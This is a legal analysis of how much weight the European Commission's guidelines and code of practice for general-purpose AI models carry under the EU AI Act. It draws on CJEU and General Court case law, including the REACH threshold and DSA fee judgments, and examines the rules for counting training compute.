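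Article 99(1) doesn't cover the fines the Commission imposes on providers of general-purpose models, which are the most important ones here. Those fines fall under Article 101, which mentions commitments in codes of practice as a factor but doesn't mention guidelines. The guidelines therefore influence these fines through the general principles in *Dansk Rørindustri* rather than the Act's wording.

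### When the Court of Justice agrees with guidelines

The Court of Justice of the European Union has no duty to defer to the Commission's view of what a law means, but it sometimes cites guidelines. Its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), known as *Snitem* (C-329/16), is a typical example of how they can help.

French law required software that helps doctors prescribe drugs to pass a national certification. Snitem, a trade association for medical device companies, and Philips France argued that some of this software was a medical device under EU law. If so, it needed only the CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU rules, and France couldn't demand a second approval. France's highest administrative court asked whether software can be a medical device if it doesn't act directly in or on the human body.

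The Court first read the definition, which requires a medical purpose but not direct action on the body. A recital showed that the legislators cared about what the manufacturer intended the software to do. Requiring direct action would also have excluded much of the software they meant to include. The Court concluded that software that checks a patient's data for drug interactions or excessive doses is a medical device. It turned to the Commission's guidelines, Meddev 2.1/6, only after reaching this conclusion, and noted that both the 2012 and 2016 versions confirmed its interpretation.

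The Meddev guidelines probably also gained weight from how they were produced. Arnold & Porter's *Advocate General Endorses MEDDEV Guidance on Classification of Software Programmes* (2017) reports that national authorities, industry and accredited bodies had worked on them with the Commission. The Advocate General in the case regarded them as a valid interpretation of the legal framework.

The Commission also consulted outsiders on the AI guidelines, but the guidelines haven't yet gone through years of use and revision. Citing them in court probably won't save an argument that would fail without them, so anyone who cites them should follow the order in *Snitem*, first showing that the wording and purpose of the Act support a reading and then adding that the Commission shares it.

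### When the Court of Justice rejects guidelines

In *FCD and FMB* (C-106/14), the Court interpreted a numerical threshold in a law in a way that contradicted the official guidance. The case is the closest precedent for a dispute about how to count training compute.

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, imposes duties on companies whose products contain "substances of very high concern", such as chemicals that cause cancer. The duties depend on the concentration of the substance in an "article". REACH defines an article as an object whose shape, surface or design determines its function more than its chemical composition does. A screw and a seat cover are articles, but a bar of lead is not.

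If an article contains more than 0.1% of the substance by weight, its supplier must give business customers enough information to use it safely, and must answer consumers' requests for information within 45 days. A producer or importer of such articles must also notify the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) if those it makes or imports in a year contain more than one tonne of the substance in total.

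But many products consist of parts that are articles themselves, which raised the question of whether the 0.1% refers to the part or to the whole product. In February 2011 the Commission told Member States in a note that it referred to the whole product, and in April ECHA published a guide with the same answer. The guide used the example of a laptop whose chassis and transformer contain different concentrations of a substance. The duties would apply only if the concentration exceeded 0.1% in the entire laptop.

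Five Member States and Norway disagreed, and ECHA's executive director acknowledged in an attached note that the guide lacked full support. In June 2011 the French government announced that it would apply the threshold to each component. Two French trade federations, FCD for general retailers and FMB for DIY stores, challenged the announcement in court because it contradicted the EU guidance.

In *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott delivered on 12 February 2015*, Kokott (2015) discussed a bicycle whose plastic handlebars contain a listed plasticiser, a chemical that softens plastic. The plasticiser's concentration might exceed the threshold in the handlebars but not in the bicycle as a whole. Kokott reasoned that handlebars keep their shape and function once fitted to a bicycle, so nothing in the definition of an article suggests that they stop being one. The Commission argued that a bicycle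 importer imports bicycles, not handlebars, and should therefore measure the concentration in the whole bicycle.

On 10 September 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the Commission's reading. Its press release, *Articles incorporated as components of a complex product must be notified* (2015), summarises the reasoning. REACH defines an article and contains no special rule for complex products, so a component remains an article after assembly and the 0.1% threshold applies to each one. An importer of the whole product counts as the importer of every article in it, even if it struggles to get information from suppliers outside the EU. A producer has to notify ECHA only about articles it has made or assembled itself, but everyone in the supply chain has to pass on the safety information.

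Some invented figures show how much this changed. Suppose a bicycle weighs 15 kg and its grips weigh 200 g, of which 10 g is a listed plasticiser. The concentration is 10 ÷ 15,000, or 0.067%, in the bicycle, but 10 ÷ 200, or 5%, in the grips. At 10 g per bicycle, the one-tonne limit corresponds to 100,000 bicycles a year. If no exemption applies, the duties are as follows:

| Company | Duties under the 2011 guidance | Duties after the judgment |
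|---|---|---|
| Imports 150,000 bicycles a year (1.5 tonnes of plasticiser) | None | Notify ECHA and inform customers |
| Imports 20,000 bicycles a year (0.2 tonnes) | None | Inform customers |
| Assembles 150,000 bicycles a year in the EU from bought-in grips | None | Inform customers |
| Makes the grips for those 150,000 bicycles in the EU | Notify ECHA and inform customers | The same |

The products and their chemical content had not changed, but three of these four companies would have acquired duties that they didn't have under the official guidance. Reed Smith (2015) reported that industry had widely relied on that guidance. The ruling took effect at once, and Jones Day's *EU court clarifies article containing SVHC but questions remain* (2015) warned that companies could face immediate enforcement, particularly in countries such as France that had already taken the court's view. The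 Commission could at most recommend a grace period to national authorities.

ECHA (2015) announced on 30 September that it would revise its guide, and it had corrected the passages on the 0.1% limit by 17 December, according to the Food Packaging Forum. For more than four years, companies that followed the official guide had been misapplying the law.

The dispute in REACH over what to divide the chemical's weight by closely resembles the question in Article 51(2) of the AI Act of which computation to include in the total. Both are questions of interpretation that technical measurement can't settle. The exception for parent models is particularly vulnerable to challenge, because the Commission has again read a broad provision narrowly and to the advantage of industry. A court could follow the reasoning in *FCD and FMB* and conclude that, because Article 51(2) covers "cumulative" compute and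 the Act contains no special rule for distilled models, there is no reason to treat them differently.

Some differences also favour AI providers. Member States enforced REACH and were free to disagree with the Commission from the start, whereas the Commission both wrote the AI guidelines and enforces Chapter V. A provider is therefore unlikely to face an authority that openly rejects the guidelines. But the Commission would have to follow a Court judgment that contradicted them, and the Court's interpretation of a law normally applies from the date the law took effect. Open disagreement from several governments would be a useful early warning of such a judgment, as it was in 2011.

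### Whether guidelines bind in practice

Some legal scholars think "not binding" is misleading for texts like these. In *A Hard Core Under the Soft Shell*, Láncos asks how binding EU soft law is for Member States, and cites an article by Ştefan on the difference between binding force and legal effects. That distinction fits the case law. The Banking Communication did not bind Slovenia, but it had the legal effect of limiting what the Commission could do.

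*Kotnik* also shows why a text's practical effect matters more to the people affected than its formal status. The Slovenian Constitutional Court observed that Slovenia had passed its law to follow the communication, so the investors were really challenging the communication itself. Investors whose bonds became worthless bore that loss even though the communication behind it was formally optional. *Banking Communication Non-binding and Burden-sharing Approved* (Badenhoop, 2017) points out that the ruling affects banking contracts throughout the EU.

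Others object that this makes the law vague. In *Expedia*, Advocate General Kokott proposed that the Commission's notice should not bind national authorities and courts, but that they should have to consider it and give reviewable reasons for departing from it. Sanchez-Graells, in *This is not (well, yes) binding, but (maybe) you can disregard it*, criticised the ambiguous force soft law has under such an approach. The Court's judgment was simpler and left national authorities free to disregard the notice's thresholds. Another objection, on democratic grounds, is that if guidelines bind everyone in practice, the Commission can in effect make rules without Parliament and the Council, and companies may find those rules harder to challenge than a binding act.

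Those who say that soft law binds in practice are right about how companies will behave under Chapter V, but that behaviour isn't evidence that the guidelines interpret the Act correctly. The Commission receives the notifications, asks the questions and decides on the fines, so few providers will want to test a different reading. The guidelines also affect what companies submit. The Commission's page on submitting documents lists compliance reports from companies that haven't signed the code, "as outlined in the Guidelines". ECHA's guide also had great influence on industry, but the Court gave it no extra weight for that reason.

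### A test for individual passages

The weight of each passage in the guidelines depends above all on how closely it follows the text of the Act. When the Commission counts non-public synthetic data, it is repeating recital 111, so a provider that disagrees is disagreeing with the legislators. But no article or recital supports the Commission's figure of one third of the original compute as the threshold for a significant modification. A passage that conflicts with the Act's wording is unlikely to carry much weight, however well the Commission explains it. Whether the Commission was allowed to include such a passage is a separate question.

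The Commission's reasons matter next, because a court can adopt good reasons even if the conclusion doesn't bind it. The Commission defends the 10^23 indicator over several paragraphs. It builds on recital 98 and explains that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason. It also says it chose a numerical test because many small companies need something easy to check, and it admits that compute is an imperfect proxy. A judge might choose a different number but could still use this reasoning, whereas a bare figure or an unexplained exception would give a judge much less to use.

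Article 96 gives the Commission limited support for its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. Article 96(1) requires it to develop guidelines on the "practical implementation" of the Act, and the Commission cites this as its mandate in paragraph 7 of the guidelines. As adopted in 2024, the provision lists subjects that the Commission must cover in particular, including prohibited practices, the duties for high-risk systems and the definition of an AI system. The list does not include general-purpose models. The words "in particular" allow the Commission to issue guidelines on these models too, but it can't claim that Parliament and the Council specifically asked it to explain what a general-purpose model is.

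"Practical implementation" clearly covers a method for estimating compute, but less clearly the meaning of "high-impact capabilities". Even where the Commission has a mandate to issue guidelines, a court can still reject a wrong interpretation. REACH tasks ECHA with providing technical and scientific guidance, yet the Court of Justice rejected the agency's interpretation of the 0.1% threshold.

Technical content can give the guidelines more weight, because judges are usually reluctant to replace an expert authority's assessment with their own. This applies most to the formulas for estimating compute, since they rest on standard engineering and the Act offers no alternative. But technical content only adds weight on questions that expertise can answer. If two competent engineers with the same data could still disagree about the result because they read the Act differently, the passage is legal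 interpretation, even if it is full of numbers.

The table below shows the results of applying the test to the main passages. The last column separately addresses whether a passage binds the Commission itself, which matters only for passages that favour the provider.

| Passage in the guidelines | Main reason for its weight | Likely weight in court | Can a provider hold the Commission to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
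| Non-public synthetic data counts (paragraph 117) | Repeats recital 111 | High | Not relevant, since it raises the total |
| Formulas for estimating compute (121 to 129) | Standard engineering; the Act has no method | High | Yes |
| 10^23 FLOP indicator (17) | Builds on recital 98, with detailed reasons | Medium | Only in part, because it allows exceptions |
| 30% margin (120) | No basis in the text, but estimates need some tolerance | Medium | Yes |
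| One-third rule for modified models (60) | No basis in the text for the number | Low to medium | Only in part, because the general test in paragraph 59 still applies |
| Exception for the parent model's compute (119) | Hard to reconcile with "cumulative" | Low | Yes, at least against a fine for the past |
| Early notification if the threshold is "reasonably likely" | Stricter than the wording of Article 52(1) | Low | Not relevant, since it adds to the duty |

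These ratings are judgements, because no court has yet ruled on any of the passages. The two right-hand columns often differ, so a provider needs to check both before relying on a passage.

If the company discussed earlier publishes its synthetic text to bring its total below 10^25 FLOP and does not notify the Commission, the exception for public data would carry little weight in court. Recital 111 doesn't contain the exception, and the Commission's reason for it doesn't apply to this company. Engineering grounds don't support the exception either, because everyone agrees on how much compute the company used.

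The company can rely on the literal wording of paragraph 119 against the Commission, which would make a large fine difficult to justify. It would still be sensible to describe the calculation to the AI Office before release and ask for a written answer. If the answer is unfavourable, the company can notify and prepare for the Article 55 duties while the model is in training, which is much cheaper than starting after a judgment.

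## Checking whether the guidelines interpret the Act or add to it

The Commission may explain the Act in guidelines, but it can't use them to make choices that Parliament and Council reserved for binding acts. The guidelines' annex on training compute comes closest to doing so. Article 51(2) sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP but doesn't specify which computation counts. The Commission specified that in the annex, which neither Parliament nor Council could block. In September 2025 the General Court annulled two Commission decisions under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because the Commission had set a counting method in the wrong kind of act.

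### What the Act reserves for delegated acts

Under Article 51(3), in the European Commission's consolidated edition, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds in Article 51 and to supplement benchmarks and indicators. It must do so "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission therefore needs a delegated act to raise the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 or to make a particular benchmark score an official test of high-impact capabilities.

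This duty has no deadline. When Parliament and Council amended the Act in 2026, they added a new Article 2(13) requiring delegated acts on certain high-risk AI systems by 2 August 2027 (reproduced by Osborne Clarke), but they left "when necessary" in Article 51(3) unchanged. The Commission thus has some freedom to decide when the threshold has become outdated, and it would be hard to say exactly when a delay became unlawful.

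Article 53(5) empowers the Commission to adopt delegated acts but does not require it to. These acts can "detail measurement and calculation methodologies", but only to help providers comply with Annex XI, particularly points 2(d) and 2(e). The annex lists what providers' technical documentation must contain. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* shows that point 2(d) covers the training time and the computational resources used to train the model, such as the number of floating-point operations. Point 2(e) covers the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

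Article 97 sets the procedure for both powers. The Commission must consult experts from every Member State before adopting a delegated act and notify Parliament and Council as soon as it adopts one. Either institution then has three months to object and can extend that period by another three (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XI*). The act normally can't enter into force until the period ends. Each power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or Council opposes it (activeMind.legal, *Article 97*). Either institution can also revoke a power, but acts already in force stay valid (European Commission, *Article 97*).

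The Commission consulted the public on the guidelines and presented them to the AI Board. These steps let outsiders comment but did not give anyone a veto.

### Whether Article 53(5) reaches the compute count

A delegated act under Article 53(5) would govern the figures in a provider's documentation. On its wording, Article 53(5) doesn't extend to Article 51(2), which puts models into the systemic-risk class and which Article 53(5) doesn't mention.

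It would still be odd if the two figures differed. If a delegated act told providers to leave discarded synthetic samples out of their documentation, the company in the earlier worked example would document 9.92 × 10^24 FLOP for a model it had notified to the Commission at 1.04 × 10^25. Anyone comparing the two documents would ask which total was correct, and the company would have a new argument for the lower one.

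That argument wouldn't be conclusive, because the two provisions use different words. Article 51(2) refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training, while Annex XI refers to "computational resources". The Commission already uses two counts, a broad one for the 10^25 threshold and a narrow one for models without systemic risk. A delegated act under Article 53(5) could therefore settle the documentation question without resolving the dispute over Article 51(2).

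A rule on how to count compute fits more naturally under Article 51(3). Compute is an indicator of capability, so a rule on what counts as compute could count as supplementing an indicator. A threshold also can't reflect the state of the art if nobody knows what to measure against it. But Article 51(3) doesn't mention counting methods, and this is one of several possible readings.

### No delegated act so far

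The Commission appears not to have proposed or adopted a delegated act under either provision, though it was at least considering the matter in early 2026. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note seen by the news service MLex listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The Commission had moved other items down the list, including systemic-risk criteria and energy reporting (probably a reference to Article 53(5)), and it was unclear whether that ruled them out for 2026.

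In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, and that the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. A provider with a model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP may hope the threshold rises to 10^26, but it has to comply with the 10^25 threshold until a delegated act changing it enters into force.

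### The Meta and TikTok fee judgments

Under the DSA, the Commission charges very large online platforms an annual fee to pay for supervising them. Each platform's fee must be proportionate to its average number of monthly users in the EU. Article 43(4) requires the Commission to set out the "detailed methodology" for the fees in a delegated act.

The Commission adopted that act in March 2023. Its fee formula included the number of users, but the act only named three possible sources for that number: the platform's own figures, information the Commission had requested, and "any other information available" to it. For the 2023 fees, the Commission used the third source. It took data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, applied one method to all platforms, and attached a description of that method to each fee decision.

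TikTok and Meta both challenged the decisions setting their supervisory fees and won on 10 September 2025. The General Court's judgment in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), case T-58/24, sets out the full reasoning. *Meta v Commission*, case T-55/24, rests on the same grounds (de la Vega, 2025, *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee*).

The Court accepted that a common method for counting users was lawful and served equal treatment, since platforms had counted their users in different ways and some hadn't shared their figures. But it held that the method belonged in a delegated act. Nobody can calculate a fee proportionate to users without counting them, so the Court called the counting method "an essential and indispensable element" of the fee. The duty to set out the fee methodology in a delegated act therefore covered the counting method by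 implication, although Article 43 doesn't mention it. The delegated act named three sources of information, which was not detailed enough. By attaching the actual method to individual decisions, the Commission had avoided the procedure for delegated acts, in which it consults national experts and Parliament and the Council can object.

The Commission argued that a detailed method in a delegated act would need updating from year to year, but the Court pointed to a DSA recital that gives market and technical change as the reason for using delegated acts. The Commission also relied on business secrets, without showing why a fee decision would protect them better than a delegated act would. Finally, it said the attachment only explained its reasoning, but the Court concluded from the attachment's wording, content and length that it was a general document the Commission meant to apply to every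 provider.

The two companies didn't get their money back. The Court annulled the decisions but kept their effects in place until the Commission sets the method in a delegated act and adopts new decisions. The Commission must do both within 12 months of the judgments becoming final. The Court had found nothing wrong with the obligation to pay, and immediate refunds could have left the Commission without funds for supervision. The Commission said the ruling required "a purely formal correction", according to InnovationAus' *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate*.

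The Commission appealed anyway. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment* dates the appeal in Meta's case to 20 November 2025. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists both appeals, C-744/25 P and C-745/25 P, as pending on 31 March 2026, along with nine other challenges to fee decisions. The 12 months don't start while the appeals are pending. If the Court of Justice sides with the Commission, anyone challenging the compute annex will lose their best precedent.

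### The case against the compute annex

A company that wanted to challenge the annex could follow the General Court's reasoning almost step by step. The compute presumption can't be applied without a count, just as the fee couldn't be, and in the worked example the classification depends on the rule on discarded samples.

The annex also looks like the attachment in TikTok's case. It contains formulas and lists of what to include and leave out, and the Commission wrote it for every provider. The Commission says it did not give a complete list because techniques change quickly, and it warns that the list of exclusions may change too. It made much the same argument about user counts to the General Court, which did not accept it.

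Parliament and Council required a delegated act for any change to the threshold and provided for one on methods of measuring and calculating. The company could argue that it makes no sense for them to have a veto over the number 10^25 but not over the rules that determine which models reach it.

The exceptions in the annex are the strongest support for this argument, because some of them have the same effect as a higher threshold. For a small model that imitates a parent trained with 10^26 FLOP, excluding the parent's compute has the same result as raising the threshold to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Parliament and the Council could have blocked a delegated act that raised the threshold.

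### The Commission's reply

The Commission can answer that the guidelines don't bind providers, whereas TikTok had to pay an amount calculated with the disputed method. Article 51(2) sets the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so a model above it would be subject to the presumption even if the Commission withdrew the guidelines. Recital 111 describes the main activities to count. Article 96 requires the Commission to develop guidelines on practical implementation, and how to add up training compute is a practical question. The Commission also needs a counting method to apply Article 51(2), and it is fairer to tell providers that method in advance.

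A second DSA judgment helps the Commission. A week before the fee rulings, the General Court upheld its decision to designate the online fashion retailer Zalando as a very large online platform. The DSA itself sets the threshold for designation at 45 million users and says the Commission "may" adopt a delegated act on how to count them, which it hadn't done. According to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission*, the Court rejected the argument that this made the duty to count users legally uncertain. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court issues judgments on the Digital Services Act* adds that, without a delegated act, platforms have to choose a reliable method themselves. Some count only visitors who stay for at least 3 seconds, others require up to 45, and Zalando had chosen 10. Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union* records that Zalando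 has appealed too.

The compute threshold resembles the one in Zalando's case more than it resembles the fee:

| Provision | Wording | Subject | Result without a sufficient delegated act |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 43(4) | "shall adopt" | Detailed methodology for fees | General Court annulled the fee decisions |
| DSA, Article 33(3) | "may adopt" | Counting users for designation | General Court upheld Zalando's designation |
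| AI Act, Article 51(3) | "shall adopt", "when necessary" | Thresholds, benchmarks and indicators | No ruling yet |
| AI Act, Article 53(5) | "is empowered to adopt" | Measurement methods for documentation | No ruling yet |

A challenger could accept all this and still argue that the DSA judgments, read together, allow the Commission to impose a general counting method only in a delegated act. On that reading, the Commission may otherwise leave the counting to companies, as it did with Zalando. The dispute would then be about whether the Commission imposes anything in the annex.

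The estimation formulas in the guidelines' annex clearly don't add an obligation to the Act, because paragraph 120 lets providers choose any method that is accurate enough. The rules on which compute to count are different, because the Commission writes that providers "should" count the compute behind discarded samples, and a provider can't avoid that by choosing another formula. But these rules are the part of the annex that most resembles ordinary interpretation, since anyone applying Article 51(2) has to decide what "used for its training" means.

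On balance, the Commission has the better case as long as the annex remains guidance. Its case would be weaker if it issued a binding decision that treated the annex as law. Suppose it designated the company in the worked example for failing to notify, and its only reason was that paragraph 117 includes discarded samples. The company could then fairly compare the annex to the attachment in TikTok's case. If the Commission instead argued from the word "cumulative" and recital 111, the court would only have to decide whether that reading of the Act was correct.

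Even a successful challenge might achieve little. The General Court temporarily kept the fee decisions in force because the duty to pay came from the DSA. The duties in Article 55 likewise come from the AI Act, so a provider that overturned a designation on this ground could still have to comply if its model exceeded 10^25 FLOP on a correct count. A court would have much less reason, however, to keep a fine in place if the method behind it was unlawful.

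### Testing individual passages

A provider can check a passage in the guidelines by trying to answer the question it addresses from the Act alone. The passage interprets the Act if the answer is the same, and adds to the Act if the answer is different or the Act doesn't provide one. If the passage adds something, the provider should check whether the Act reserves that choice for a delegated act or leaves it to Parliament and Council.

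Like the earlier ratings of weight, the results below are judgements.

| Passage in the guidelines | Textual anchor | Risk of being found to add to the Act | Effect if a court disregarded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-public synthetic data counts, with discarded samples (117) | Recital 111 for generation; nothing on discarded samples | Low; medium for discarded samples | Generation still counts, but discarded samples might not |
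| Public synthetic data doesn't count (119) | None | High | Totals rise and some models cross 10^25 |
| 30% error margin (120) | None for compute; Annex XI accepts estimates of energy use | Medium | The true total decides whether there was a duty |
| One-third rule for modified models (60) | Recitals 97 and 109, without a number | Medium; high if applied as a fixed limit | The company must show whether it has made a new model |
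| Presumption that such a model has high-impact capabilities (67) | None below 10^25 | High | Only Article 51 decides the classification |
| 10^23 FLOP indicator (17) | Recitals 98 and 99 | Low to medium | The model's actual abilities decide |
| Notification before training (30) | Article 52(1) and recital 112 | Low; high for "reasonably likely" | The two weeks start when the provider knows |

Apart from what it says about discarded samples, paragraph 117 of the guidelines repeats recital 111 on synthetic data, but the recital doesn't support the exception for public synthetic data. If a court ignored the exception, a company could no longer bring its model below the threshold by publishing its synthetic text. Because the exception can change which side of the threshold a model falls on without any change to the model itself, it would be much safer to put it in a delegated act under Article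 51(3).

The 30% error margin for compute estimates doesn't change the threshold, so it adds less to the Act than it seems to. It fits the documentation rules less well, because Article 53(5) is meant to produce figures that are "comparable and verifiable". Two providers could both report 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP when one had used 7 × 10^24 and the other 1.3 × 10^25, almost twice as much. Annex XI expressly allows providers to estimate energy consumption but has no similar wording for compute. If a court disregarded the margin, a provider that had honestly underestimated its total might have breached its duty to notify, and its care in estimating would mainly affect the fine.

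TikTok's argument doesn't work against the one-third rule, because the Commission couldn't have adopted the rule as a delegated act. Article 97, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the provisions under which the Commission can adopt delegated acts, and Article 3, which defines "provider", is not among them. A more basic objection is that who has to carry the duties is arguably an essential part of the law, which Parliament and Council must settle themselves and can't delegate. The Commission avoids most of this difficulty by calling the fraction an indication and keeping a general test of significant change beside it. It would lose that protection if it treated one third as a strict cutoff for who counts as a provider.

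The related presumption is much more open to challenge. In a footnote to its rules on notification, the European Commission names two requirements that can trigger the duty to notify without a delegated act. The first, exceeding 10^25 FLOP, comes from Article 51(2). The second is modifying a model that has high-impact capabilities, using more than a third of the model's original compute, and it is not in the Act. A company that modifies a designated model could therefore have to notify below 10^25 FLOP solely because of the guidelines. The one-third threshold is in effect a new indicator of high-impact capabilities, and Article 51(3) requires a delegated act to add one.

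**The 10^23 FLOP indicator.** The Commission can't add this number to the definition of a general-purpose model by delegated act either, for the same reason that it can't redefine "provider". The number has reasonable support as a rule of thumb. Besides the billion parameters in recital 98, the Commission relies on recital 99, which gives large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose model because they can produce text, audio, images or video for many tasks. This is why the indicator covers image and video generators as well as language models. The Commission also strengthens its case by allowing exceptions.

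If a court ignored the indicator, little would change for a broad language model trained with 10^24 FLOP. More would change for a model like Model C in the annex, which is well below the size in recital 98, because the Commission would have to show from the model's performance that it is general-purpose.

**Notification before training.** The Act itself requires early notification, so a court could disregard only the Commission's lower standard of "reasonably likely". No delegated power covers the timing of notifications, so only Parliament and the Council could write that standard into the Act. Without it, a company unsure of getting enough chips could wait until it had secured them, and would then have two weeks to notify.

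## Relying on the code of practice: what signing does and does not achieve

Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives a provider a recognised way to present its evidence, but no presumption of conformity, even if the provider keeps every commitment in the code. The Commission has promised to concentrate on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it must consider those commitments when it sets a fine. How much this helps a provider depends on how the Act treats codes and standards, and Parliament and Council adjusted that treatment in July 2026.

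### Why there is no presumption

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), as Osborne Clarke reproduces them, only compliance with harmonised standards gives providers a presumption of conformity. Until such a standard exists, providers may "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance. A provider that follows neither a standard nor an approved code must demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance.

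Under Article 40(1), a standard creates a presumption of conformity only if the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Article 41(3) extends the presumption to common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt by implementing act when standardisation fails. No provision extends it to codes. Since the legislators named two types of document that create a presumption, a court is unlikely to add a third, and recital 41 of the 2026 amending regulation expressly rules it out. The code also states in its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

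| What the provider follows | Presumption of conformity? | Can it comply in another way? | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard (Article 40) | Yes, for the duties it covers | Yes, by showing alternative adequate means | No |
| Common specification (Article 41) | Yes, for the duties it covers | Yes, by justifying a solution that is at least equivalent | No |
| Code assessed as adequate (Article 56) | No | Yes, by showing alternative adequate means | Yes |
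| Common rules (Article 56(9)) | The Act mentions none | The Act mentions no alternative | No |

### The missing standards

The Commission appears not to have asked the European standardisation organisations for a harmonised standard on Chapter V. Article 40(2) requires it to issue such requests "as applicable" and without undue delay. Osborne Clarke noted doubt about whether the 2026 amendments had replaced that passage, which would have ended the duty for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) only adds a subparagraph about high-risk AI systems and the product laws that apply alongside the Act, so the duty still stands.

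Without a standardisation request, the Commission can't adopt a common specification either, because Article 41(1) allows one only after the Commission has asked for a standard and the process has failed. No provider can therefore obtain a presumption of conformity for any duty in Chapter V at present, so a company that signs the code isn't giving up a better option.

If the first harmonised standard covers only cybersecurity, a literal reading of "until a harmonised standard is published" in Article 55(2) would end the right to rely on the code for every duty in Article 55, including risk assessment, for which there would be no standard. It makes more sense for the right to end only for the duty that the standard covers. The presumption of conformity from a standard is limited in the same way, and under Article 56(8) the AI Office must encourage the adaptation of codes "in light of emerging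 standards", which implies that codes continue alongside standards.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose attackers steal the parameters of a model with systemic risk, and the Commission investigates whether the provider's cybersecurity was adequate, as Article 55(1)(d) requires.

If the provider had followed a harmonised standard on the subject, it would only have to show that it conformed to the standard. The Commission would then need evidence to overturn the presumption of conformity, and the theft alone might not be enough, because no standard makes theft impossible.

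If the provider had instead carried out the security measures in the code, it would have to be ready to defend them, because the Commission could accept that it had kept every commitment and still ask whether the measures were adequate for this particular model. Both the provider's records and the theft would be evidence.

This doesn't oblige a signatory to prove its innocence. In competition cases, the EU courts require the Commission to prove the infringements it alleges, and nothing in Chapter V suggests a different rule for fines. But a provider has to "demonstrate" compliance, so it must at least produce evidence. Evidence of conformity is initially enough for a provider that follows a standard, but one that relies on the code should also record why it considered each measure sufficient.

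The Commission's own statements give a signatory some further protection. If the Commission fined a company for a measure copied exactly from the code, it would have to explain why it had called the code adequate. The principles in *Dansk Rørindustri* would apply, and negligence would be hard to show. A legitimate expectation is harder to argue, because the Commission assessed the code in general and not for any particular model, and the code's disclaimer makes the assurance far from unconditional. A signatory is therefore well placed to resist a fine for past conduct, but less well placed to resist an order to improve its security in future.

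### When a provider breaks the code but not the Act

Breaking a commitment in the code is not in itself an infringement. Article 101(1) allows fines for infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, ignoring measures the Commission has requested, and refusing access to a model. Breaches of a code are not among these grounds. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* likewise describes the code as guidance on existing duties that creates no legally binding obligations.

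According to the European Commission's study of Commitment 8, Measure 8.1 requires a signatory to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. None of these appears in Article 55. A company that gives oversight and assurance to the same team might break the code and still "assess and mitigate" systemic risks as the Act requires. To find an infringement of the Act, the Commission would have to show that the company had failed to assess those risks or failed to mitigate them. A badly organised company may well have failed at both, so breaking the code would be a good reason to investigate.

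The same reasoning applies to external evaluators. The code provides for them to examine systemic-risk models, a provision that Gil Gasiola (2025) calls controversial in *The GPAI Code of Practice*. Article 55(1)(a) of the Act requires providers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, but it does not require external evaluators. A signatory that evaluates its model only in-house has to explain why it departed from its commitment under the code, but whether it has also breached the Act depends on the quality of its tests.

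The code also can't take powers away from public authorities. Article 53(1)(a) requires providers to supply their documentation on request to the AI Office "and the national competent authorities", and Article 53(3) requires them to cooperate with both. Gil Gasiola explains that, under the code's transparency chapter, national authorities have to request this documentation through the AI Office. But a provider that refused a national authority's direct request because of the code would be relying on a voluntary text against a binding one. It would do better to involve the AI Office and answer the request.

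### What Parliament and Council changed in July 2026

The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power under Article 56(6) to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity", a phrase the Act had never explained. On the broadest reading, a generally valid code would have become the only accepted benchmark for every provider's compliance, including providers that had refused to sign. On a narrower reading, it would have remained one way among others to show compliance.

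| | Before 27 July 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the code | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board" |
| Can the Commission approve it by implementing act? | Yes | No |
| Can it acquire general validity? | Yes | No |
| Must the assessment be public? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the Commission adopt common rules if the code is inadequate? | Yes | Yes |

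Under the amendment, the code can no longer become binding on companies that never signed it. The amendment also gives the Member States less influence. Their representatives would have voted on an implementing act in committee, whereas the Commission can depart from the Board's opinion if it has good reasons.

Parliament and Council left some outdated wording and an apparent error in the text around the new paragraph. Recital 117 of the original Act still describes approval by implementing act. Under Article 56(9), the AI Office still decides whether a code is adequate, which is harmless because the Act treats the AI Office as the Commission. Recital 41, as published by EUR-Lex, refers to a provider's right to rely on a code under "Article 54(2)", but that paragraph is about authorised representatives, so the legislators almost certainly meant Article 55(2).

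The most important leftover is the word "approved". Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still require any provider that does not adhere to "an approved code of practice" to show alternative adequate means of compliance. If "approved" meant approved by implementing act, no code could now qualify. Signatories would have to show alternative means just as non-signatories do, and the right to rely on a code would be worthless.

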